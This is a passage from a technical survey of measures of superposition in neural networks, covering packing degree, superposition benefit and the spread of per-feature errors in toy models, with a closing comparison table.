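| Linear decoder followed by a ReLU | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| Any function | Almost 1 | 2.5 |

An unrestricted decoder does well even when each feature is on half the time, with an R² of 0.94 (own calculation). The 32 possible combinations produce 31 different hidden states, since only "all on" and "all off" share one. However, a later layer of the network may not be able to decode the features this way, so the chosen decoder should resemble what the rest of the network can compute.

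According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has reported a packing degree for any of the trained networks in their survey. One can estimate it for the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on words from Wikipedia, because the features were a known list of words. From the counts of readable words given earlier for 800 neurons, the packing degree is about 0.65 for linear decoders and 5.7 for non-linear ones, if each of these words overlaps with at least one other (own calculations).

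The overlap condition can make the packing degree depend on how the neurons are scaled. If two neurons hold three rare features at (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all three are readable, but the third is perpendicular to the other two and does not count, so the packing degree is 1. Halving the second neuron's input weights makes all three overlap and raises the packing degree to 1.5, although a suitable decoder can still read the same features (own calculations). Dropping the condition and dividing the number of readable features by the number of neurons gives 1.5 in both cases.

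### Whether overlap improves recovery

The second measure, the superposition benefit, is the smallest reconstruction error that any layer of the same width could achieve with perpendicular feature vectors, minus the smallest error achievable with W. A positive value means that overlap lowers the error.

The benefit addresses the problem of correlated features. In the earlier example of two features in one neuron, every capacity was 1/2, but the benefit varies. The table shows it for features that are each on in 5% of inputs, with the best possible decoder (own calculations):

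| How the features occur | Benefit, aligned weights | Benefit, opposed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0 | −0.095 |
| Independently | 0 | 0.043 |
| Never together | −0.003 | 0.047 |

For comparison, each feature has a variance of 0.0475. The benefit is 0 when two features are identical. Aligned weights recover both perfectly, but so does a layer that stores only one, because the decoder can reconstruct the other from it.

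With linear decoders, opposed weights have a benefit of exactly 0 for independent features at any level of sparsity (own calculation), so this measure also requires a stated decoder. The benefit is hard to compute in larger layers because doing so requires finding the best decoder for W and the best alternative layer. A trained network shows only the solution that training reached. Shi and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the published diagrams of when toy models use superposition are not measurements of the benefit.

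Neither measure shows whether the network uses the information a decoder can read from it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear readout of a suitable random layer can detect whether any two given inputs are both on, even though the layer was not trained to compute this.

### Error on each feature

If the network has to produce a separate output for every feature, the errors in those outputs can be used instead of the external decoder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied this test to the network described earlier, which computes the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons. For each feature, they measured the mean squared error on inputs where the feature was positive. They then calculated the coefficient of variation of the 100 errors, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean.

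A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1/3 on each feature. A network that computes half the features perfectly and outputs 0 for the rest therefore has errors of 0 and 1/3. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1/6, so the coefficient is 1 (own calculation). Networks trained on the squared error had a coefficient of 0.999, while those trained with exponents from 2.5 to 8 had coefficients between 0.028 and 0.046. The coefficient varied by at most 0.003 across ten seeds, so it is far more stable than the neuron cosines in the Boolean experiments.

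A low coefficient is not sufficient and the errors must also be low, because a network that ignores every feature has a coefficient of 0. The pentagon that a linear model can learn on dense data has even but high errors, leaving 60% of each feature's variance unexplained. The average is the same when a model represents two features perpendicularly and ignores the other three, which leaves 0% unexplained for the two and 100% for the three (own calculation).

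A network that computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest had about 28 times the loss of the trained network, measured by the fourth power of the error. Using the best constant output for the ignored features only reduced this to 26 times. The trained network's outputs were slightly too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1. When only one feature is active, this shortfall is about 4% of the error from ignoring that feature (own calculation).

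Comparing the total loss with a baseline is less reliable. In an earlier version of this experiment, the network also beat the baseline of computing half the features, which seemed to show superposition. A later analysis traced the advantage to a connection that carried the input past the hidden layer and changed what the network had to compute. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed this connection before running their tests.

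The researchers also checked how the network achieved its low errors. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature that uses the same number of neurons, the largest output switched to the other feature in every case. The combination of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, which the errors alone could not have shown. For two other versions of the network, including one with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, they examined only the errors. The coefficients were 0.20 and 0.06, and they say these results indicate superposition but do not confirm it.

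The Boolean networks of Kong and colleagues have only one output, but one could still group their errors by clause. In the main example, the dense network had clear codes for four of the eight clauses and an accuracy of 78.7%. A network that recognised exactly four clauses and never gave a false positive would score 75% (own calculation). If the dense network's errors were concentrated in the other four clauses, it would have been ignoring features rather than confusing them. Total capacity can't distinguish the two, and the published accuracies combine all the clauses.

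This test still can't show why a feature has a high error. The cause could be interference, too little training or too little data. Low errors are evidence of superposition only if there are more features than neurons.

### Requirements and remaining weaknesses

| Measure | What one has to know | Fault it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition index | A list of learned features and their vectors | Same score for two features and for five | Can't tell distinct features from identical ones |
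| Welch-normalised overlap | The same | No comparison with chance or with the best arrangement | 0 for every tight frame of equal-length vectors |
| Effective features per neuron | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Need for a list of features | Depends on the autoencoder and its settings |
| Packing degree | Features, data and a type of decoder | No test of whether features are readable | Leaves out readable features that overlap with no other |
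| Superposition benefit | The same, plus the best layer without overlap | Treats all overlap as harmful | Hard to compute beyond small examples |
| Error on each feature | The correct output for every feature | No connection to performance | Doesn't identify the cause of an error |
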